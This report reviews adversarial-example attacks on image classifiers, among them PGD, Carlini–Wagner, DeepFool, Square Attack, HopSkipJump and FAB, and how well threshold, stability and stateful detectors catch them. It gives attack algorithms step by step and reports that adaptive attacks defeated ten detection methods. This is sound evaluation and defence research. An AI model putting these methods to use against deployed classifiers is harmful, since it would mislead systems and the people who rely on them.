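# Adversarial-example detectors against gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks

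## What do attackers know, and what do detectors measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, assigns it the wrong class. A detector is a component added alongside the classifier to try to flag such inputs. Most of the research concerns images, where people often cannot see the change. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case in which the neural network VGG-19 labels the main object in a photograph a tiger cat, then labels it a bus after a small change to the pixel values.

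According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them against neural networks. Building networks that classify the altered images correctly proved difficult. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes how researchers then turned to detection, hoping at least to reject the images their networks could not classify correctly.

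### A classifier and its boundary

Take a classifier for small colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, cat and bird among them. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into ten logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

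pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

"Class scores" can mean either the logits or the probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, again a list of 3,072 numbers, and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Shifting only one value, by 0.5, gives a size of 0.5 under both norms, so this change is smaller than the first under L2 but about 16 times larger under L-infinity.

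### What the attacker can see

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues) lists the probabilities at selected steps of a search that blends a photo of a cat with one of a bird. The table's margin is the bird probability minus the highest other probability, so the boundary lies where the margin crosses zero.

| Image | Cat | Bird | Bird margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.977 | 0.002 | −0.975 | cat |
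| Step 5 | 0.690 | 0.201 | −0.489 | cat |
| Step 8 | 0.571 | 0.311 | −0.260 | cat |
| Step 15 | 0.440 | 0.441 | +0.001 | bird |
| Bird photograph | 0.004 | 0.966 | +0.962 | bird |

Attackers differ in how much of this they can observe. A gradient-based attacker has the model itself, including its architecture and parameters, which researchers call white-box access. The attacker can therefore compute how a small change in each of the 3,072 values affects the class scores, and so which way to change each one. A score-based attacker can only send images and read the class scores that come back. Those scores are still informative, because between the original photograph and step 5 the margin rises by almost half while the label stays the same. A decision-based attacker sees only the last column. In Zimmer and colleagues' formal description, this attacker learns the sign of the margin but cannot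 compute its value.

The names come from Brendel and colleagues, who chose them to show what information each category of attack uses, because older terms such as "oracle attack" did not. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) show in *SoK* that the three kinds of access form an order. Anyone with the parameters can run the model to get the class scores, and anyone with the class scores can pick the highest to get the label, but neither step works in reverse. Attackers with restricted access can still succeed, and NIST reports that recent query attacks typically do so with fewer than 1,000 queries.

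Transfer attacks don't fit neatly into this order because they use gradients without having gradient access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to make an adversarial image, and sends that image to the target, which is often fooled too. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios when the attacker uses several substitutes at once. The attacker needs either training data or enough outputs from the target to train the substitute.

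### What the attacker wants

Access is only half of the description. Two attackers with identical access can want different things, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide gradient-based attacks accordingly. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum perturbation size ε and, within it, makes the model as wrong as it can:

maximise loss(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A minimum-norm attack swaps the goal and the constraint:

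minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the predicted class of x + δ being wrong

In both cases the altered pixel values must stay in the valid range.

Suppose the nearest image to which the model gives equal cat and bird probabilities lies at an L-infinity distance of 1/255 from the cat photograph, and the budget is 8/255. A minimum-norm attack that works well ends just past 1/255, with bird barely in the lead, much like step 15 in the table. A fixed-budget attack can continue past that point and use the remaining 7/255 to push the bird probability towards 1. Both attacks use the same gradients, but their perturbations differ in size and the resulting images differ in distance from the boundary.

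An attack with any level of access to the model can pursue either objective. Cinà and colleagues list PGD, probably the most familiar gradient-based attack, as fixed-budget, and DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB as minimum-norm, though all four use gradients. The Boundary Attack that Brendel and colleagues introduced needs only labels, and it also tries to shrink the perturbation. An evaluator can convert a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one without changing the attack itself. To compare all attacks by distance, Cinà and colleagues reran each fixed-budget attack with larger and smaller budgets to approximate the smallest budget that worked.

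The smallest distance is also more informative than success at a single budget. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d, the model is vulnerable at every budget of d or more. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for this measure because rankings at a single budget ε are unstable. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defended models moved at least five places in the ranking. The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance, since a better attack might find a closer example.

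The rest of this report distinguishes an attacker's access to the model from the attack's objective. On the whole, the evidence suggests that the size of the change, the point where the attack stops and the quantity the detector measures all predict detection better than the level of access does. Gradient-based attacks, which require the most access, are therefore not necessarily the hardest to detect.

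### How a threshold detector works

A threshold detector computes one number for each input, the detection score, and flags the input when that number passes a cut-off. In this literature, "score" can also mean a class score, which the classifier outputs. A score-based attacker reads the class scores but normally doesn't see the detection score.

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. To set the cut-off for a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the defender runs the detector on clean inputs and picks the value that only one in 1,000 exceeds. A strict target needs a lot of clean data, because with 1,000 images a single image determines the 0.1% cut-off. Wan and Yang (2026) calibrate *VoteAlign*, a detector for the image-and-text model CLIP, on 50,000 clean images and set the cut-off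 slightly conservatively, so that the true false positive rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target. That guarantee holds only if later inputs resemble the calibration images. When they set cut-offs on ordinary photographs with a 0.5% target, GeoLID, one of their comparison detectors, flagged 57% of clean satellite images.

The detection rate also depends on which attacked images are in the denominator. Wan and Yang count only successful attacks, where the classifier labelled the image correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. In their main test, 3,066 of 5,000 attacked images qualified. Including failed attacks would add images that did no harm.

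A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate need to be read together. Carlini and Wagner found that two early detectors could reach a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 only by flagging 40% of clean images. At a strict target of 0.1% false alarms, Wan and Yang measured a detection rate of 21% for Feature Squeezing, an older method, against images produced by PGD. TTP, a recent method, detected 96% with a false-alarm rate of 0.089%. VoteAlign detected 99.97% with a false-alarm rate of 0.027%, but its designers had trained it on PGD examples, while Feature Squeezing had no such training.

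AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at a low false positive rate. If 5% of clean images score above every adversarial image and the other 95% score below every one, AUROC is 0.95. But any cut-off with a false positive rate under 5% is above all the adversarial images' scores, so it detects none of them. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents another detector, therefore reports the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate alongside AUROC.

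### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate receives 1,000 clean inputs and 10 adversarial ones. It flags 9 of the adversarial inputs and 50 of the clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases that share only to about 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead increases it to about 90%, because the detector then flags only about one clean input.

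In general, if a share π of all inputs is adversarial,

share of alarms that are real = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection on computer networks needs a very low false alarm rate because attacks are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that the field still has no clear idea of how low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 interactions, of which 1% are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions would stop 900 attacks and interrupt 990 harmless interactions. If attacks were ten times rarer, the false positive rate would have to fall about tenfold to keep the same share of alarms real. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on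 how common attacks are.

Real figures for π are scarce. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%, but this is not the rate across all the pages the system processed. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation, so the attacks used in practice can differ from those in research papers.

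### Displacement, stability and query history

Reviews have sorted detectors in several ways. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, describe one scheme that separates statistical tests on inputs from checks on whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes. Wan and Yang similarly separate detection scores that use features of the original image from those that use its response to transformations.

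A displacement detector's score rises as an input moves farther from normal data. The detector usually measures this movement in the classifier's internal activations, for instance as the distance from the values that clean images typically produce.

A stability detector blurs the input, pads it or adds noise, then measures how much the classifier's output changes. Even a slight blur may change the label back to cat for an image like step 15 in the table, where bird leads by 0.001, but an image with a bird probability near 1 will probably keep its label.

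A stateful detector records queries and checks for suspicious patterns across them, such as hundreds of near-copies of one photograph. It can catch an attacker who needs the target model's outputs to refine an adversarial image. An attacker who prepares the image on a private copy of the model and submits only the finished version doesn't produce such a pattern.

### Whether the attacker knows about the detector

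An attacker can know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore treat information about defences as a separate category from information about the model. Sources use "white-box" differently. NIST's broad definition of white-box attacks covers knowledge of the defences, whereas the white-box attackers in the VoteAlign tests have full access to CLIP and optimise only against it.

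Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers. The first does not know that a detector exists. The second knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third knows the detector in full, including its parameters, and can attack it and the classifier together. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to defeat all ten detection methods they examined. An informed attacker can still use the uninformed attack, so a detection rate measured against an unaware attacker is the best case for the defender.

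## How does each attack family search, and where does it stop?

A large perturbation can leave an image right at the decision boundary, while a fairly small one can move it well past. The gap between the wrong class's score and the next-highest score gives a rough idea of how far past the boundary an image lies.

### Raising the loss within a budget

The simplest gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each of the 3,072 values in the cat photograph, keeps only the sign of each answer, and moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM's designers built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest change. A refinement takes many smaller steps of size α instead.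 PGD, short for projected gradient descent, uses this update:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ)))

The clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps, though later steps can still move some values back. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and evaluators often run it from several starting points and keep the best result. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on handwritten digits in which a defended model kept 80% accuracy against a single PGD run and 60% against 100 runs.

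The boundary has no special role in this procedure. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct class. For the blended images in the earlier table, the loss is 0.02 at the cat photograph, 0.82 at step 15, where bird has just become the most probable class, and 5.5 at the bird photograph. So most of the increase comes after the label has changed. The steps don't shrink at the boundary either, because the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude.

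Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions and found that the wrong class's logit changed almost linearly. Suppose cat leads bird by 4 logits and the lead falls steadily to zero at a distance of 1/255. If the trend continued to 8/255, bird would lead by 28 logits, making it more than a trillion times as probable as cat. Real networks are not linear over that whole distance, so this is only a rough estimate.

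Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, found the same pattern in 1,000 adversarial examples they made against the image network ResNet-50, running an iterated sign-gradient attack for 100 steps. The softmax probability of the wrong class reached 100% after a few steps, but its logit kept rising. ResNet-50 classified three altered versions of one arctic fox photograph as "radio" with full confidence but very different logits. Ozbulak and colleagues call such images over-optimised. They propose flagging any image whose top logit is higher than clean images produce, but acknowledge that an attacker could cap the logit.

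The usual budgets are also larger than needed. When Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for the smallest ε at which the iterated sign-gradient attack worked on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.0078, or about 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Stopping PGD at the first wrong label will produce an image much closer to the decision boundary than letting it run, even with the same budget and gradients.

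### Using gradients to find a small change

DeepFool uses gradients to estimate how far away each class is. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that a flat surface separates cat from every other class k. The L2 distance to that surface is

distance to class k ≈ (z_cat − z_k) / ‖∇z_cat − ∇z_k‖₂

For an image classified as cat, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class by dividing cat's lead in logits over that class by how fast the lead changes as the image moves in the most effective direction. If cat leads dog by 3 with a rate of 10, and leads bird by 4 with a rate of 20, the estimated distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so DeepFool moves the image towards bird even though dog is the runner-up. The step may fall short because the real boundary curves, so the attack repeats the calculation from each new image until the label changes.

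DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needs little computation. Brendel and colleagues counted the passes through ResNet-50 that each attack needed, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool used about 7 forward passes, which compute the network's output, and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients.

The Carlini–Wagner attack costs far more, at 16,000 passes in each direction, and gives the attacker finer control. In its L2 version it chooses a target class t and minimises a sum:

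‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, until the target leads by κ. After that f stays at −κ, so increasing the lead no longer lowers the objective, but enlarging the perturbation still raises it. The minimum therefore tends to lie where the lead is just κ. The constant c sets the balance between the terms. If c is too small, the attack leaves the image nearly unchanged and fails. If it is too large, the first steps mainly reduce the second term, and the perturbation ends up bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works.

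The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the attack stops. A lead of κ logits makes the target e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, so the two are equally probable at κ = 0, while the ratio is about 148 at κ = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main tests, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that at this setting any slight further change may undo the misclassification. Even saving the image can undo it, because the attack works with continuous numbers and an image file stores only 256 levels per colour value. Carlini and Wagner therefore had to round their results and sometimes repair them one value at a time.

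Ozbulak and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40 and got over-optimised images, with even higher logits than those from the sign-gradient attack. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also distinguishes the default setting, which ends close to the boundary, from high-confidence settings, which end farther away. A detection rate against this attack therefore means little unless κ is also reported.

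Published perturbation sizes also need to be compared with care, because two papers rank the same attacks differently. On CIFAR-10, when any wrong class counted as success, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 size of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. On the same type of network, Brendel and colleagues reported medians that convert to ordinary L2 distances of about 0.15 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.13 for DeepFool. The two teams used different implementations of DeepFool, which may explain most of the gap. In both papers, the two attacks make much smaller changes than PGD can make at 8/255, where the L2 size can reach 1.74.

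### Searching with class scores

An attacker who sees only class scores can still estimate a gradient, but doing so can take many queries. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes attacks that nudge the image in random directions and record how much the loss changes each time. Testing each pixel value separately would take 3,072 queries for one gradient on CIFAR-10, and about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. Random directions need fewer queries but give a noisier estimate.

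Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Its L-infinity version works by trial and error:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
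3. Query the model. If the correct class's lead over the best other class has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop as soon as the label is wrong.

The first squares each cover 5% of the image, so on a 224-pixel image they are about 50 pixels wide. After ten iterations their area halves and their width falls to about 35 pixels. By the end of a full run of 10,000 queries, the squares are 3 pixels wide.

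Throughout the search, almost every pixel value is changed by the maximum amount, ε. The L-infinity norm limits each value separately, so changing one value less does not allow another to change more. Andriushchenko and colleagues also observed that successful L-infinity perturbations usually use +ε or −ε nearly everywhere. Limiting the search to those two options leaves only the sign to choose, but it makes the total change large. At ε = 0.05, the perturbation's L2 norm on a 224×224 color image is about 19.

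Square patches work well against convolutional networks because these networks pass small square filters over the image, and a square fills more complete filter positions than any other shape with the same area. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. The patches also leave a characteristic texture of stripes and overlapping blocks. At ε = 0.05, neighbouring blocks can differ by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, which can be visible in smooth parts of a photograph. A smaller ε makes the pattern fainter.

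With this budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the median number of queries was 24 on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16, where the opening stripes were enough for at least half the images. Square Attack can also beat attacks that have more access to the model. On the digit model that kept 60% accuracy after 100 PGD restarts, a single run of the L2 version reduced accuracy to 17%. The model's gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses, a problem called gradient masking, but Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

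Square Attack makes perturbations nearly as large as its budget allows, but because it stops at the first wrong label, the resulting image may be only slightly past the decision boundary. PGD with the same budget would make a perturbation of similar size but keep raising the loss after the label changes.

### Working back from a wrong label

As *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out, labels flip only near the decision boundary, so elsewhere small changes to an image don't show a decision-based attacker which way to move it. These attacks therefore usually start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original.

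The Boundary Attack starts from random noise, or from a picture of the target class if the attacker wants a particular label. In each iteration, it first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the label is still wrong, it takes a short step towards the original and checks again. The attack discards any step that restores the correct label. It also tunes its step sizes. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half of all sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so a much lower share suggests that the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary there.

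The image thus moves along the boundary toward the original until it can get no closer. On CIFAR-10, the median L2 distance that Brendel and colleagues report works out at about 0.13, level with DeepFool in the same test. But the attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the altered image looked like a normal cat to people after about 10,000 queries.

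HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, makes better use of the failed steps. A round goes as follows:

1. Binary search. The attack tests the midpoint between the wrong-label image and the original, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats until it has a point barely on the wrong side.
2. Gradient direction. It adds small random vectors u to that point and queries each result. It then averages φ · u over all of them, where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
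3. Step. It moves in the averaged direction, farther into the wrong class, and halves the step if the label turns correct.
4. Repeat. It searches back towards the original from the new point.

The second part works only near the boundary. Elsewhere the model gives every probe the same label, so their average is noise. At the boundary, roughly half the probes fall on each side, and the difference between the two groups indicates which way the boundary faces. The first round uses 100 probes and later rounds use more, so 1,000 queries allow about five rounds.

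HopSkipJump ends with another binary search and returns the point on the wrong side. For the L2 version on CIFAR-10, the settings that Chen and colleagues recommend leave that point within about six millionths of the length of the last search line from the boundary. The distance from the original is another matter, and it depends on the number of queries:

| Median L2 distance | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
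|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

All of these are untargeted attacks on ResNet models. The HopSkipJump images sit almost exactly on the decision boundary in every column, but the perturbation on ImageNet is more than ten times larger after 1,000 queries than after 20,000. A detector that reacts to perturbation size could therefore perform quite differently against the same attack depending on how many queries the attacker made.

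### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Several recent decision-based attacks set an L-infinity budget, as PGD and Square Attack do, and look for a pattern of plus and minus signs that changes the label within it, rather than looking for the smallest change. ADBA, which Wang, Zuo and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, saves queries by comparing two patterns at the same strength. If only one changes the label, that one is better, and the attack doesn't have to find the exact boundary for either. A comparison takes about four queries. With a budget of 0.05, the faster version of ADBA averaged between 198 and 686 queries on six ImageNet models and succeeded on at least 99.5% of images.

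In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve the starting pattern by using the frequencies that image models tend to be sensitive to. On ResNet-50 at the same budget, their attack succeeded on 66% of 200 images within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. With up to 3,000 queries, it succeeded on all of them, using 180 on average. Square Attack, which uses the class scores, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50. The test images differed, so the comparison is loose, but hiding the scores no longer seems to hinder the attacker very much.

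Liu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that this type of sign search approaches the sign of the true gradient, which FGSM computes directly. Given enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can find much the same perturbation as one who has the whole model.

Forcing a particular wrong label is still harder. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, test targeted attacks with 500 to 5,000 queries. They build sign patterns from the difference between the original and an example of the target class. On ImageNet, about 10% of these patterns reached the target class at some strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns built from other classes. GuidedRay tries many varied patterns with one query each, then refines one that works. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared at every query limit.

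The comparisons with HopSkipJump in some of these papers look unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of images against ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries at a budget of 0.05. Chen and colleagues had measured a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet, so at least half of their images were well within that budget. The query counts for the new attacks are still useful, but their lead over HopSkipJump is probably smaller than reported.

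### The endpoints compared

The attacks in the first four rows of the table all use gradients, but they stop in different places. PGD and high-confidence Carlini–Wagner finish far past the boundary. DeepFool, FAB and Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0 finish beside it, as do the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Perturbation sizes are for CIFAR-10 unless the table says otherwise, and most of the figures for the effort each attack requires come from tests on ImageNet networks.

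| Attack | Access | Objective | Typical perturbation size | Distance past the boundary | Queries or passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradients | Fixed budget | Up to the full budget, such as L-infinity 8/255 | Far | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | Gradients | Smallest change that gives a 40-logit lead | Larger than at κ = 0 | Far | 100 steps in Ozbulak and colleagues' test |
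| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | Gradients | Minimum norm | L2 0.15 to 0.17 | Almost none | 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes |
| DeepFool | Gradients | Minimum norm | L2 0.13 to 0.85 | Almost none | 7 forward and 37 backward passes |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Fixed budget, stops at first success | Nearly the full budget, such as L-infinity 0.05 on ImageNet | Often small | Median 1 to 24 queries |
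| Boundary Attack | Labels | Minimum norm | L2 0.13 | Almost none | 1.2 million queries |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Minimum norm | L2 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.13 after 20,000 | Almost none | 1,000 to 20,000 queries |
| ADBA, faster version | Labels | Fixed budget, stops at first success | Up to L-infinity 0.05 on ImageNet | Often small | Average 198 to 686 queries |

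## How does FAB work, and is it a decision-based attack?

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is a minimum-norm attack. It needs the gradients of the model's logits, so it is gradient-based, although some papers list it as decision-based. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it as a white-box attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It can minimise the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm.

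### The algorithm

For the earlier cat photograph, let z_c be the logit for cat and z_l the logit for another class l. FAB starts at the original image and repeats the first five steps below. Croce and Hein repeated them 100 times in most of their tests.

1. Linearise, as DeepFool does. At the current image x, compute all the logits and their gradients. For each class l, these give a flat estimate of its boundary with cat, a hyperplane made up of the images x′ that satisfy z_l(x) − z_c(x) + (∇z_l(x) − ∇z_c(x)) · (x′ − x) = 0.
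2. Choose a class. Pick the one whose hyperplane is nearest to x, where the distance is |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖_q.
3. Project twice. Find the point on that hyperplane nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original.
4. Blend and overshoot. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the hyperplane.
5. Step back. If the new image has a wrong label, save it if it is the closest to the original so far. Then move 10% of the way back to the original and continue from there.
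6. Search. After the last iteration, look for a still closer image on the line between the best saved image and the original.

The q in step 2 depends on the norm. For L2, q is 2, which gives the formula DeepFool uses. For L-infinity, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient differences over all 3,072 values, because the attack can change all of them at once. If the bird logit is 4 below the cat logit and that sum is 1,000, the boundary is about 0.004 away, or 1/255.

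Both projections in step 3 must be valid images, with every value between 0 and 1. DeepFool projects without this limit and then clips the result, which can leave the image short of the hyperplane. FAB computes the projection exactly with the limit included, in about the time it takes to sort the 3,072 values. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB uses the valid image closest to it.

Step 4 uses this formula, where x₀ is the original and δ and δ₀ are the moves that take x and x₀ to the hyperplane:

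new image = clip((1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀)), with α = min(‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), α_max)

The weight α pulls the attack towards the original image. Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 because the hyperplane is estimated at x and may be inaccurate as far away as the original. They set η to 1.05, a 5% overshoot that helps the image cross the real boundary.

### A two-value example

Suppose an image has only two values. The original is (0.2, 0.2), and the label changes where the first value reaches 0.6. Earlier steps, taken where the boundary curves, have left the attack at (0.5, 0.5). The nearest boundary point to that position is (0.6, 0.5), at a distance of 0.1. The nearest boundary point to the original is (0.6, 0.2), at a distance of 0.4, and this point is the best possible answer. These distances would make α 0.2, but the cap reduces it to 0.1.

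| Stage | Image | L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Current image | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.42 |
| Current image projected onto the boundary | (0.600, 0.500) | 0.50 |
| After blending and overshooting | (0.607, 0.470) | 0.49 |
| After stepping back | (0.566, 0.443) | 0.44 |
| After many iterations and the final search | (0.600, 0.200) | 0.40 |

DeepFool would move toward (0.6, 0.5) and stop once the label changed. FAB continues, and each iteration removes at least a tenth of the unnecessary change to the second value. The overshoot leaves the images about 0.003 past the boundary, and the final search corrects this.

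That search uses the logits. Suppose the logit for bird is 0.2 above the logit for cat at the saved image and 3.8 below it at the original. If the difference changes linearly between the two images, it reaches zero 0.2 / (0.2 − (−3.8)), or 5%, of the way from the saved image to the original. (The formula in Croce and Hein's paper has a plus sign in the denominator where this calculation needs a minus.) FAB tests that point. If the label is still wrong, the point replaces the saved image, and if the label is correct, it replaces the original as an endpoint for the next step. The search takes three such steps.

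### What the additions to DeepFool achieve

Croce and Hein added FAB's new parts to DeepFool one at a time and tested them on a handwritten-digit model trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The pull towards the original input improved the attack even without the backward step, and adding the backward step and random restarts improved it further. Each restart begins at a random point half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far.

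On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 perturbation was 0.28 for DeepFool and 0.21 for both FAB and Carlini–Wagner. The gap was much wider on the defended digit model, at 4.95 for DeepFool, 1.76 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.12 for FAB. With ten starts per image, FAB took about 20 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Carlini–Wagner took about an hour. On a reduced version of ImageNet, however, PGD was slightly more effective than FAB under both L2 and L-infinity.

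Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB, but the backward pass has to produce a gradient for every class. Torchattacks, a public library of attack code, runs a separate backward pass for each class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore also offer a targeted version that considers one incorrect class at a time, chosen from those with the highest scores. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

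### Why rescaling the logits changes nothing

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the predicted classes, the decision boundary or the smallest adversarial perturbation. FAB also returns the same image as before. In step 2, the factor of 1,000 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the hyperplane equation, it multiplies both terms, so the same images satisfy the equation. Projecting, blending and stepping back depend only on the hyperplane and the positions of the two images. The final search uses a ratio of logit differences, so the factor cancels there too. Adding the same constant to every logit also makes no difference, because FAB uses only differences between logits.

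PGD lacks this property when it uses the common loss −ln(p). The gradient of that loss weights each wrong class by its probability. If cat leads the runner-up by 4 logits, the runner-up is about 2% as probable as cat, which gives a usable gradient. If the lead is 4,000 logits, the ratio is e^−4000, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

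Croce and Hein show the effect on a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 90.2%, which would suggest a very robust model. When they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5% with the better of two step sizes. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

FAB is scale invariant, but it isn't reliable on every model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one defended network on which the targeted version of FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79%, while Square Attack cut it to 20%.

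### What an attacker with only labels could do

An attacker who sees only labels could check whether an image has crossed the boundary and then step back, but could not run the rest of FAB. Choosing a hyperplane and projecting onto it require the logits and their gradients, and the final search also requires the logits. HopSkipJump has to replace these calculations with queries.

Croce and Hein call FAB white-box in both papers, and in the second they write that it "relies on the gradient of the logits". Other researchers often describe it correctly too. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), which presents a detector, labels FAB white-box and Square Attack score-based. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) also lists FAB as white-box.

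*Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization* (Bhattarai, Kaymak and colleagues, 2023) instead describes both FAB and Square Attack as black-box and decision-based. FAB is neither, and Square Attack is black-box but needs class scores, so it isn't decision-based. The mistake probably didn't affect the paper's results, since the researchers ran FAB as part of a standard package of attacks and measured how well their filter cleaned up the images. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) also lists FAB as decision-based, and this mistake affected a conclusion about a detector.

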